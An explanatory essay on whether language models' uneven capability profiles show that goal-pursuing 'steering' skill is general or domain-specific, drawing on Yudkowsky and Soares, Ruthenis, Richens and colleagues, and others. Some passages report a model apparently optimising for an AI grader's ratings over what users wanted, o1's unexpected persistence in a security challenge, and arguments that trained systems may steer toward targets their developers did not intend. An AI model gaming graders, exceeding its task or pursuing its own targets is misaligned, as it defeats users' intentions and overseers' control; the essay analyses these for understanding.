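# Jagged capability profiles of language models as evidence about whether steering skill is general

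## What are jagged capability profiles and steering skill?

Large language models do some very hard things well and some easy things badly. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest secondary-school mathematicians, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the time limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) pairs that result with one from ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, where the best model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly. People read 90.1% correctly, according to a United Nations University summary of the report.

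These are the best scores on each test and need not come from one model. The clock score is also moving quickly: when ClockBench appeared in 2025 the top result was 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, and 50.1% is a figure from the spring of 2026. But a single model can show the same split. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. It scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where human entrants average 6.24, and it solved 41% of a set of abstract visual puzzles where people average 64.2%. (Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 75% on the puzzles.)

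A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human one, so that a model performs very differently on tasks people find equally hard. People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind would call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses matched the human ones. They would also call it smooth if it were worse than people at every task by the same margin. They propose a jaggedness index that measures the spread of a model's scores relative to human performance.

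Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome and adjusting when obstacles appear. Steering skill is how well a system does this, whatever outcome it is aiming at. Researchers disagree about what uneven capabilities reveal about this skill. A system can find an Olympiad proof and still fail at tasks that most people find easy. People who doubt that steering skill is largely one ability can cite this mismatch as evidence, while those who believe it is have to explain the mismatch.

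### Where the word "jagged" comes from

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. As Morris and colleagues summarise him, high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took much more. The clock result fits this contrast well, but other failures of language models don't. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well.

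The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues posted in September 2023. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to use it well. The experiment included two kinds of work. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do the first kind from a plain prompt, and the researchers designed the second so that GPT-4 would go wrong unless a person guided it.

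On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, 385 consultants came up with a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.37. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.31 points higher, and those with GPT-4 and the overview scored 1.48 points higher, a gain of about a third. Both groups with AI also finished more of the tasks and reached the last one in about a quarter less time.

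Another 373 consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked sufficient and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Of those working without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the overview. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even when they were wrong.

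Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem similarly difficult. Their evidence for the frontier's shape is thin. They used only one task outside it, chosen because GPT-4 failed it, and they measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. The experiment is better evidence that users cannot easily tell which tasks AI can do.

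On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was a question that leading models had just got wrong, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase, though newspapers tend to credit Karpathy alone, as The Irish Times does in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026).

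"Jagged frontier" refers to a boundary that users run into, while "jagged intelligence" is a claim about the model itself, which raises the question of how the model's abilities are related. Mollick still writes about jaggedness as a boundary. In *The Shape of AI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, he asks how AI can be good at very hard mathematics and bad at simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine.

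### How developers make a language model

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights (GPT-3 had about 175 billion). A training program feeds the network text with the next word missing. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" should be likely and "grapes" very unlikely. The training program repeats this over enormous quantities of web pages, books and transcripts.

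Predicting the next symbol can be a way of choosing an action. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. He writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of the sentence record the scrambled board. Each later symbol names the tile that slides into the gap, and the full stop marks a solved puzzle. A model that predicts the next symbol is therefore choosing the next move. Bhatia writes that if it does this consistently from any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle. A sceptic could reply that it has learned what solutions usually look like, which would work only on boards like those in training.

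Pretraining produces a model that imitates text well. Developers turn it into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more common. The scores can come from people. Mitchell describes workers choosing the best of several responses, with their preferences then used in further training. Scores can also come from automatic checks, such as whether software passes a test or a numerical answer is correct, and researchers call these scores verifiable rewards. Developers have relied heavily on verifiable rewards to make reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

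A finished model only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A coding harness, for example, passes the model a project's files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A weakness can come from the model or its harness, so Morris and colleagues separate the jaggedness of a bare model from that of a whole system with its tools.

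Some of the apparent unevenness, and some of the disagreement over how good the systems are, comes from people talking about different products. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy contrasts people who judge AI by the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, and remember the silly mistakes, with people who run the newest models inside capable harnesses. Product differences can't explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores, because the same model produced both.

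### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would be lethally dangerous, divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Their fullest explanation is *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence by the work it does, much as a physicist might count rocket engines, electric motors and hamster wheels as engines because they all turn other energy into motion, even though their mechanisms can differ completely.

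Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and roughly the only good way to grade it is to take the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. Using the probability itself as the grade rewards false certainty. Suppose the sky will be blue with probability 0.8 and grey otherwise. An honest forecast of 80% blue and 20% grey scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a forecast of 100% blue scores 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest forecast, which leaves out the second term.) Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecast averages about −0.50 and the forecast of 100% blue averages minus infinity, because it gives grey days zero probability. Pretraining uses the logarithmic rule. Since there is only one reality to check against, two strong predictors with the same information tend to converge on the same forecasts.

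Steering covers planning, decision-making, design and getting around obstacles, and it has a free parameter that prediction lacks, namely the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares draw here on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for the outcomes and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it wants each one. In the usual notation it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

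Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

summed over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the predictive part and reality can grade it. U is the destination, and nothing in the mathematics fixes it. Steering skill, in this idealised picture, is how close a system's actions come to the best ones available for whatever U it has. Real systems do not divide so neatly: good prediction often takes steering, for instance when a physicist has to design and build an experiment to find something out.

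Their example of narrow steering is Stockfish, a chess program. Whatever its human opponent tries, Stockfish finds moves that lead to checkmate, and it does so better than any person. It has no skill at anything else. So steering skill can be both superhuman and confined to one domain, at least in a program built for that domain.

Uneven performance is evidence about how well a system steers, and only indirectly about what it steers toward. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally able. A failure is therefore evidence of poor steering only if the system was aiming at the outcome the tester had in mind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier version scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that runs up to research level. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But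 Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that the new model solves extremely hard problems and finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. This looks like another jagged profile, but he adds that the model seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, part of the trouble is capable steering toward the wrong target. His account is a commentator's impression, and a measurement would have to distinguish poor steering from capable steering toward the wrong target.

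### The two views

The single-core view is that steering skill is largely one ability, used in every domain. Its defenders attribute a model's uneven results mainly to supporting abilities, which are the other abilities a task needs, such as perception, memory, domain knowledge and tracking the current state.

The separate-skills view is that success in each domain depends mainly on abilities learned for that domain. Its defenders expect a jagged profile because a model's training is richer in some domains than in others.

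Mitchell observes that in people, ability at one thing often predicts ability at similar things, while in AI it often doesn't. At first sight, this observation favours separate skills more than any other. The definitions favour neither a general skill nor separate ones. If intelligence is whatever does the steering, a model could have one mechanism that does all of it or a great many that each do a little.

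Whether steering skill is general affects how much people should infer from progress on one kind of task. If it is general, a model that gets better at pursuing goals in one domain also gets better at pursuing them in others. A company that trains a model to keep working around errors until a program passes its tests would also make it better at running a business or getting past a security measure, even if nobody had trained it for those things. Yudkowsky and Soares's fear depends on something like this, since they hold that training makes a model's predictions more accurate without bringing the outcomes it steers toward any closer to what people would choose. If skills are mostly separate, progress in programming is weak evidence about what a model could achieve elsewhere, and developers and regulators could address much of the risk by checking dangerous domains one at a time.

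## Why would steering skill be general, and who disputes it?

The case for generality starts with people. Human ancestors rarely had to make anything more complicated than a spear, yet people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another web supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution must have selected for skill at solving many kinds of problems, since it could not have selected for aircraft design directly. People can learn to do far more than a chess program can, though not everything.

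They use two game-playing programs to show that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was as narrow as Stockfish. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game, so the method of learning and searching carried over, while practice at Go did not itself make the system better at chess. Much of the dispute over steering skill is about this difference between a general way of learning and a general skill.

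### Memorised routes and a learned map

Yudkowsky and Soares explain generality with an example of two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice separately memorises the turns to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, and Beth has to spend time planning hers. But when they need to go somewhere new, only Beth can work out a route.

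Beth's advantage grows quickly with the number of places. In a town with 50 places worth visiting, Alice needs to learn 50 × 49 = 2,450 routes to get from any of them to any other. Beth needs a map, which might hold a hundred stretches of road, and a method for finding a path through it. If a new shop opens, Alice has 100 more routes to learn, while Beth adds one place to her map. If a road closes, all of Alice's routes that used it fail, while Beth crosses off the road and plans again. The closed road is the better test of steering, because steering includes adjusting to obstacles.

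In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares break Beth's method into three parts: a model of the world that she keeps up to date, a search through possible plans, and a way of judging each plan's outcomes. They claim that this combination generalises much faster than stored policies, which are fixed rules for what to do in each situation.

Whether this is a general steering skill depends on which parts a system can reuse. A map of one town is useless in another, but the same search for a route works on any map, and the ability to learn maps works in any town. On the single-core view, a chemist planning a synthesis and a manager planning a product launch run much the same search over different models of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore advise judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows.

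Yudkowsky and Soares think a system can move gradually from stored rules to planning, and they illustrate this with the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that she may have learned from failure, though she may only have had slightly more flexible rules. They also argue that small amounts of planning must be useful well before a brain reaches the human level, because otherwise the mouse's larger brain would not have been worth the extra energy it used compared with the spider's.

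Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They can say that one intelligence is more general than another if it predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they cannot say how to count environments or measure how hard each one is. So their case rests on analogies and on what people can observe about animals and machines. The driving analogy also makes Beth's task easy, because she has an accurate map and a small town. Someone starting a business has no complete map of the customers and too many possible plans to search them all. In domains like that, success may depend mostly on judging which plans are worth considering, and that judgment could be specific to the domain.

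### Do long tasks require goal pursuit?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training AI systems on hard problems will push them toward steering. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they say that if a simple drug happens to work, an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, running its own experiments and revising its plans. They think an AI is less likely to be able to cure cancer this way, and even less likely to cure ageing.

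They also point to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that was unexpectedly persistent in a computer-security challenge, even though OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general and not to hack. One incident is weak evidence, but the single-core view predicts this kind of transfer, and researchers have since tested for it more directly.

In 2023, Soares made the stronger claim that the language models of the time did badly at long projects, such as large engineering tasks, for more or less the same reason that they showed little sign of wanting anything: he saw these as more or less the same fact. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it.

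Soares reasoned that a long project in a large and unpredictable world will go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand. A plan covering every possible surprise would be too big to write down, just as nobody can write out all their moves in a chess game before seeing the opponent's. A system that finishes such projects must therefore keep finding its way back to the same target, and that counts as wanting in his sense. He considered the point almost a tautology. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the system's developers trained it to pursue.

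Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, replied that Soares overstated the link. Language models in 2023 could already suggest good ways to achieve X, change their suggestions when obstacles appeared, and do the same for Y if the user asked. The user picks the target in these cases, whereas arguments about AI risk concern systems whose targets people cannot control. Christiano still expected more capable systems to become more goal-directed, mainly because of training that rewards them across a wide variety of situations, and much less because of the length of the tasks.

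Christiano's objection is compatible with a general steering skill. If steering skill were general and its destination could be set freely, we would expect a system to pursue X or Y equally well, depending on the prompt.

Another participant in the discussion raised a bigger problem for the single-core view. A company can finish a long project even if each employee looks no further than their next job, because managers keep redirecting them. When a harness redirects a language model in the same way, the system's success on a long task is weaker evidence about the model's own steering skill.

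### Is there a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, argued instead that a system either has the machinery of general intelligence or lacks it. He compared it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Very simple systems can have this property, and a system that just misses it stays limited no matter how large it grows. Ruthenis thinks human thought has a similar property, because people can form a new abstraction, treat it as an object and build further abstractions on top of it, so only limits on memory and time stop them from understanding a new domain.

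Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 lacked this ability and instead contained a huge collection of problem-solving templates with blanks to fill in. A model can do algebra with a variable called "vulpnftj", which it has almost certainly never seen, because its algebra template accepts any name. But only training can add a new template. If he is right, an uneven profile mostly shows which templates a model learned in training. He expected a system that crossed the threshold to improve sharply across the board, though perhaps after a delay. Its new general core could start out weak while the old templates still controlled most of what the system did.

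The main objection in the comments was that no such threshold is left to cross. People had once thought that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required a general core, but engineers had since built each ability piece by piece. Another commenter accepted that universality might be all or nothing, but expected the underlying properties, such as how complex and general a system's learned rules are, to improve steadily, so that nothing dramatic need happen at the threshold. Ruthenis answered that crossing the threshold matters because a system that can build its own abstractions no longer needs training to supply them.

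His position is hard to test because, by his own account, a weak general system and a very capable collection of templates can behave alike, so researchers cannot easily tell them apart by test scores.

### What a capable agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about whether an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works. In the driving example, the question is whether anyone who can get everywhere in town must have something like Beth's map.

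They model an environment as a finite set of states and a set of at least two actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state next, or to reach it eventually. The researchers build harder goals by chaining simple ones into a sequence, and the depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in their example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

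The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the environment's probabilities from them, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

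P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices.

The proof uses goals with alternatives to get information from the agent. Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door 70% of the time, and the door swings shut again after each push. An examiner asks the robot to either press a green button and then succeed on at most six of its next ten pushes, or press a red button and then succeed on more than six. The robot cannot make a push more likely to work, so its only decision is which button to press. The chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a good agent presses red.

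The examiner then raises the cutoff from six to seven. The chance of more than seven successes is only 0.38, so the agent presses green. The examiner can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70% of the time, though the agent never reported a number. More pushes give a more precise estimate. For this door and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, must encode the probability to within about 0.02 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001.

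The bound from Richens and colleagues is weak for rare events, relative to how rare they are, so a capable agent may know little about things that seldom happen. They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern its next step need not encode any of these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of the current state and agents that act partly at random. For the partly random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

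These results support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because an agent that can reach many distant goals must have absorbed the information in a map. They do not show that steering skill carries over from one domain to another, because "general" here means competent at many goals within one environment, with one fixed set of probabilities. A robot could satisfy the theorem in a warehouse without being able to run a shop. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets the more ambitious aim of agents that act effectively across diverse environments and tasks. Treating the whole world as a single environment would make the theorem apply only to agents competent at goals all over the world, which excludes models with jagged profiles.

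The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses its information. If Alice had memorised a good response to every possible goal in town, including goals with alternatives, an examiner could work out the map from her choices as well as from Beth's. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, however that behaviour is produced. Their result therefore can't distinguish a planner from an enormous store of memorised responses, and that distinction is much of what the single-core and separate-skills views disagree about.

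### Who doubts that there is a common core?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity. They define it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's informal description. But they argue that there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and that nobody can list and weigh them without making arbitrary choices, so nobody can fairly rank all intelligent systems on one scale.

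This is a good argument against a single score, but a weaker one against a single mechanism. The power of a vehicle's engine is one quantity, even though the vehicle's performance on roads, sand and snow can't be fairly combined into one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other claim, that different intellectual skills correlate only weakly, bears more directly on whether there is a common core. For humans, they rely on psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations. But Mitchell observes that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, which counts against the claim of weak correlation.

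Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because of its jagged profile, and they expect it to stay strange as long as AI systems and brains work differently. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities. If they are right, a single failure on an easy task and a single Olympiad medal are equally weak evidence about whether the single-core view is true.

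Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even people are not general. They say evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but he plays far worse than an ordinary chess program.

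They also argue that specialists will beat generalists in AI. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm is best at every possible problem, so an algorithm does well by fitting the problems it faces. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the network's capacity, which is called negative transfer. They point out that some large models already send each input to a specialised part of the network. They say an AI that has to fold laundry as well as proteins is unlikely to match a dedicated protein-folding system at proteins.

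Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems with what they do have.

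The "no free lunch" theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case less than they suggest. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, while the problems that people and companies care about are a small and orderly subset. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. So their argument depends on whether running a business and debugging a program share enough structure, which the theorem can't settle.

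Their view of how a good system would work is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than their title suggests. They want AI systems to have world models, because a system with a world model can plan and can handle tasks it has not practised. They also propose judging AI by how fast it learns new tasks, which is close to the test that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect this adaptability to come from a variety of models and specialised modules.

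Yudkowsky holds the single-core view but, like its critics, thinks people are specialised. He said on a podcast that fully general minds would be as good at programming as they are at running or throwing, and that humans are not. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagreed in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that evolution gave people a general learning process and only biased it toward skills that helped their ancestors survive. As evidence that simple learning processes can be general, he cites the transformer, the network design behind language models. Its inventors made it for language, but almost the same design can learn to recognise images, play games and process audio.

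Pope wrote that AI systems had "huge deficits in odd places", noting that GPT-4 could beat most people on a range of hard exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. He expected smooth progress, with no sudden jump to being better than people at every task. In his view, image models and language models differ mostly because of their training data, and a finished model that depends on its data in this way can easily have patchy skills. How much the training process can learn may therefore differ from how much the finished model can learn.

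*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could become able to do nearly everything without any single agent having that ability. Drexler pictures a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs some task, such as translation. One of these services develops new services, so the collection as a whole can take on almost any task. The generality therefore lies in the process of developing new capabilities. Agents that pursue goals are one of many kinds of product, and Drexler thinks developers will do best by combining well-focused abilities.

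Developers mostly haven't built a separate narrow system for each task. Pope noted in 2023 that the best poem-writing AIs were general-purpose language models. This is evidence against the idea that breadth comes only from combining specialists, but it doesn't refute Drexler, whose account is about what AI systems do for people, not how they work inside. One broad model can offer many limited services. It would be stronger evidence against his account if training a model to pursue goals in one service made it better at pursuing them in others.

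### How Yudkowsky and Soares read an uneven model

Yudkowsky and Soares believe in a general core, but they don't think today's models have strong steering skill held back only by missing supporting abilities. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, written in July and August 2025, they call ChatGPT more general than earlier AI systems, but guess that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less general at reasoning than a human child. They think GPT-5 had probably memorised far more shallow patterns than a child uses, while a child solves comparable problems with "deeper mental gears". In their view, chatbots' poor memory of past events explains only part of the difference.

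They don't know what would close the gap. It might take only more scale, since human brains look broadly like chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. Or current systems might lack some important component and make up for it with huge amounts of practice on tasks where practice is enough. In that case, they say, closing the gap might take one new algorithm or several.

The single-core view can explain a jagged profile in two ways. If the core is already strong, the model fails where it lacks a supporting ability. If the core is still weak, the model does well where it has practised a lot and fails elsewhere, which the separate-skills view also predicts.

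So if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about GPT-5, its unevenness would do little to show whether it has a weak general core or none. This claim also makes their position hard to refute, because they can attribute any failure to a core that hasn't developed yet. To test the view, researchers have to look at what happens as models improve and when someone supplies an ability that a model lacks.

### What each view predicts

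The predictions below follow from the positions, though their defenders have not stated all of them. The separate-skills row allows for transfer between similar domains, as Goldfeder and colleagues do.

| View | Does training in one domain help in others? | Do the gaps close together as models improve? | What happens when someone repairs a missing supporting ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single core, already strong | Yes. Planning and getting around obstacles improve elsewhere, though domain knowledge does not. | Not necessarily. Each gap closes when the model gains the ability it lacked. | A large gain straight away, without practice in that domain |
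| Single core, still weak (Yudkowsky and Soares on GPT-5) | A little now, and more as planning replaces memorised patterns | Yes, gradually | A small gain now, and larger gains in later models |
| Sharp threshold (Ruthenis) | Little before the threshold, and a lot after it | Yes, and quickly once a model has crossed the threshold | A small gain before the threshold, and a large one after it |
| Separate skills | Little, except between domains with a similar structure | No. Each gap closes when developers train for that domain. | A small gain, because the model still lacks the skill for that domain |

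## Can one general skill produce an uneven profile?

Some simple arithmetic shows how it could. Let *k* be the chance that a task's supporting abilities hold up, and let *s* be the chance that the system reaches its outcome when they do. If the task always fails when the supports fail, then

success = *s* × *k*.

For a model running a shop, *k* covers remembering the stock and reading suppliers' emails correctly, while *s* covers deciding what to order and changing the plan when a supplier drops out.

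The values in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. On the single-core view, steering skill is the same everywhere and the supports vary, while on the separate-skills view the reverse is true.

| Domain | Single core: *s* × *k* | Success | Separate skills: *s* × *k* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Running a shop | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.28 × 0.95 | 0.27 |
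| An unfamiliar game | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.05 |

The success rates are almost identical, so the profile alone can't show which view is right. Three measurements can't determine six unknowns, so each view depends on the assumption that one of the two quantities stays constant.

Modest weaknesses in the supports are enough to produce a large gap. *k* usually stands for several abilities at once, and if all of them have to hold up, *k* is the product of their chances of doing so. *On Jaggedness* (2026) uses the same kind of model for work that requires a series of tasks, and calls it an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. With ten supports that each hold 95% of the time, *k* is 0.60. If one of the ten instead holds only 30% of the time, *k* falls to 0.19.

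The single-core view does imply that success in any domain can't exceed *s*, since *k* can't exceed 1. A model that succeeds at 86% of coding tasks must have a steering skill of at least 0.86, and on the single-core view it has that same skill in the shop and the game.

### Supplying the missing support

Suppose an engineer gives the model a reliable ledger of its stock, so that *k* in the shop is 0.95. On the single-core view, the ledger raises *k* from 0.3, so success should rise from 0.27 to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. On the separate-skills view, *k* was already 0.95, so success should stay at 0.27.

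The result could also fall in between. If *s* in the shop were 0.6 and *k* were 0.45, the success rate would again start at 0.27, and the ledger would raise it to 0.57. Once the supports are nearly perfect, the success rate is close to *s*, so the experiment measures steering skill in that domain.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, ran something close to this experiment on models from 2024 and early 2025. One of their games was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They added a perception module that turned the board into text, such as "Box at (2,3)". With this module, the average score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 1.3 to 5.3, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.0 to 6.0. A memory module on its own did not improve either model's score.

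GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero with every combination of modules. Unlike o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they are not reasoning models. The same repair helped some models but not others, which is what we'd expect if o4-mini could already plan the pushes but misread the board. The sizes of the gains are rough estimates because each model had only three runs.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because a repair that fails is weaker evidence than one that works. GPT-4o may have been unable to plan the pushes, or it may have lacked some other support that the modules didn't supply. The results for Candy Crush, a game of matching sweets, show how one missing support can hide the benefit of another. Without help, o4-mini averaged 111 points, about the same as a player making random moves. It averaged 202 with memory, 32 with perception and 487 with both. The scores varied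 a lot between runs, but anyone who had tried only the perception module would have concluded that better perception was useless.

If the ledger raises the shop's success rate to 0.86, the model steers well in shops. This might be because it has one general skill, or because its training included a lot of shopkeeping and only its poor memory had hidden what it learned. The experiment gives better evidence about whether the skill is general when it uses a domain that developers could not have trained for, such as a game invented after they finished the model.

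Yudkowsky and Soares describe GPT-5 as a weak core plus a lot of memorised patterns. This account doesn't fit the simple product, because the patterns give the model a second way to succeed. Suppose *s* is only 0.3 everywhere, but memorised patterns solve 80% of coding tasks on their own. The model then fails at coding only when both routes fail, so with *k* at 0.95 its success rate is 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.8), which is again about 0.86. In the shop it has no patterns to use, and even perfect supports would raise its success rate only to 0.3. This experiment would give much the same results for a weak core as for separate skills, at least until someone repeated it on later models.

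### How much should unevenness change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, can quantify this. If the two views start at even odds, the probability of one view after seeing the evidence is the probability of the evidence under that view, divided by the sum of the evidence's probabilities under both views.

Suppose an uneven profile has probability 0.95 if skills are separate. If there is a single core, its probability is still high, say 0.9, because an even profile would require every support to be about equally good in every domain. Observing an uneven profile then lowers the probability of a core from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or about 0.49.

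A stronger version of the single-core view holds that a good core makes up for weak supports. A model that couldn't see the board clearly would find another way to work out where the boxes were, and a model with a poor memory would start writing things down. If this were true, a very uneven profile would be surprising. If we assign such a profile a probability of 0.1 under the strong version, belief in that version falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.1. Unevenness therefore counts heavily against the strong version but hardly at all against the weaker one.

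The repair experiment can change beliefs much more. Suppose the engineer installs the ledger and the model then succeeds in eight of ten attempts at running the shop. That result is about 440 times more likely if *s* is 0.9 than if it is 0.28, so it would raise the probability of a core from 50% to over 99%. Real experiments will never be this clean, because neither view implies exact values and the truth may lie between them.

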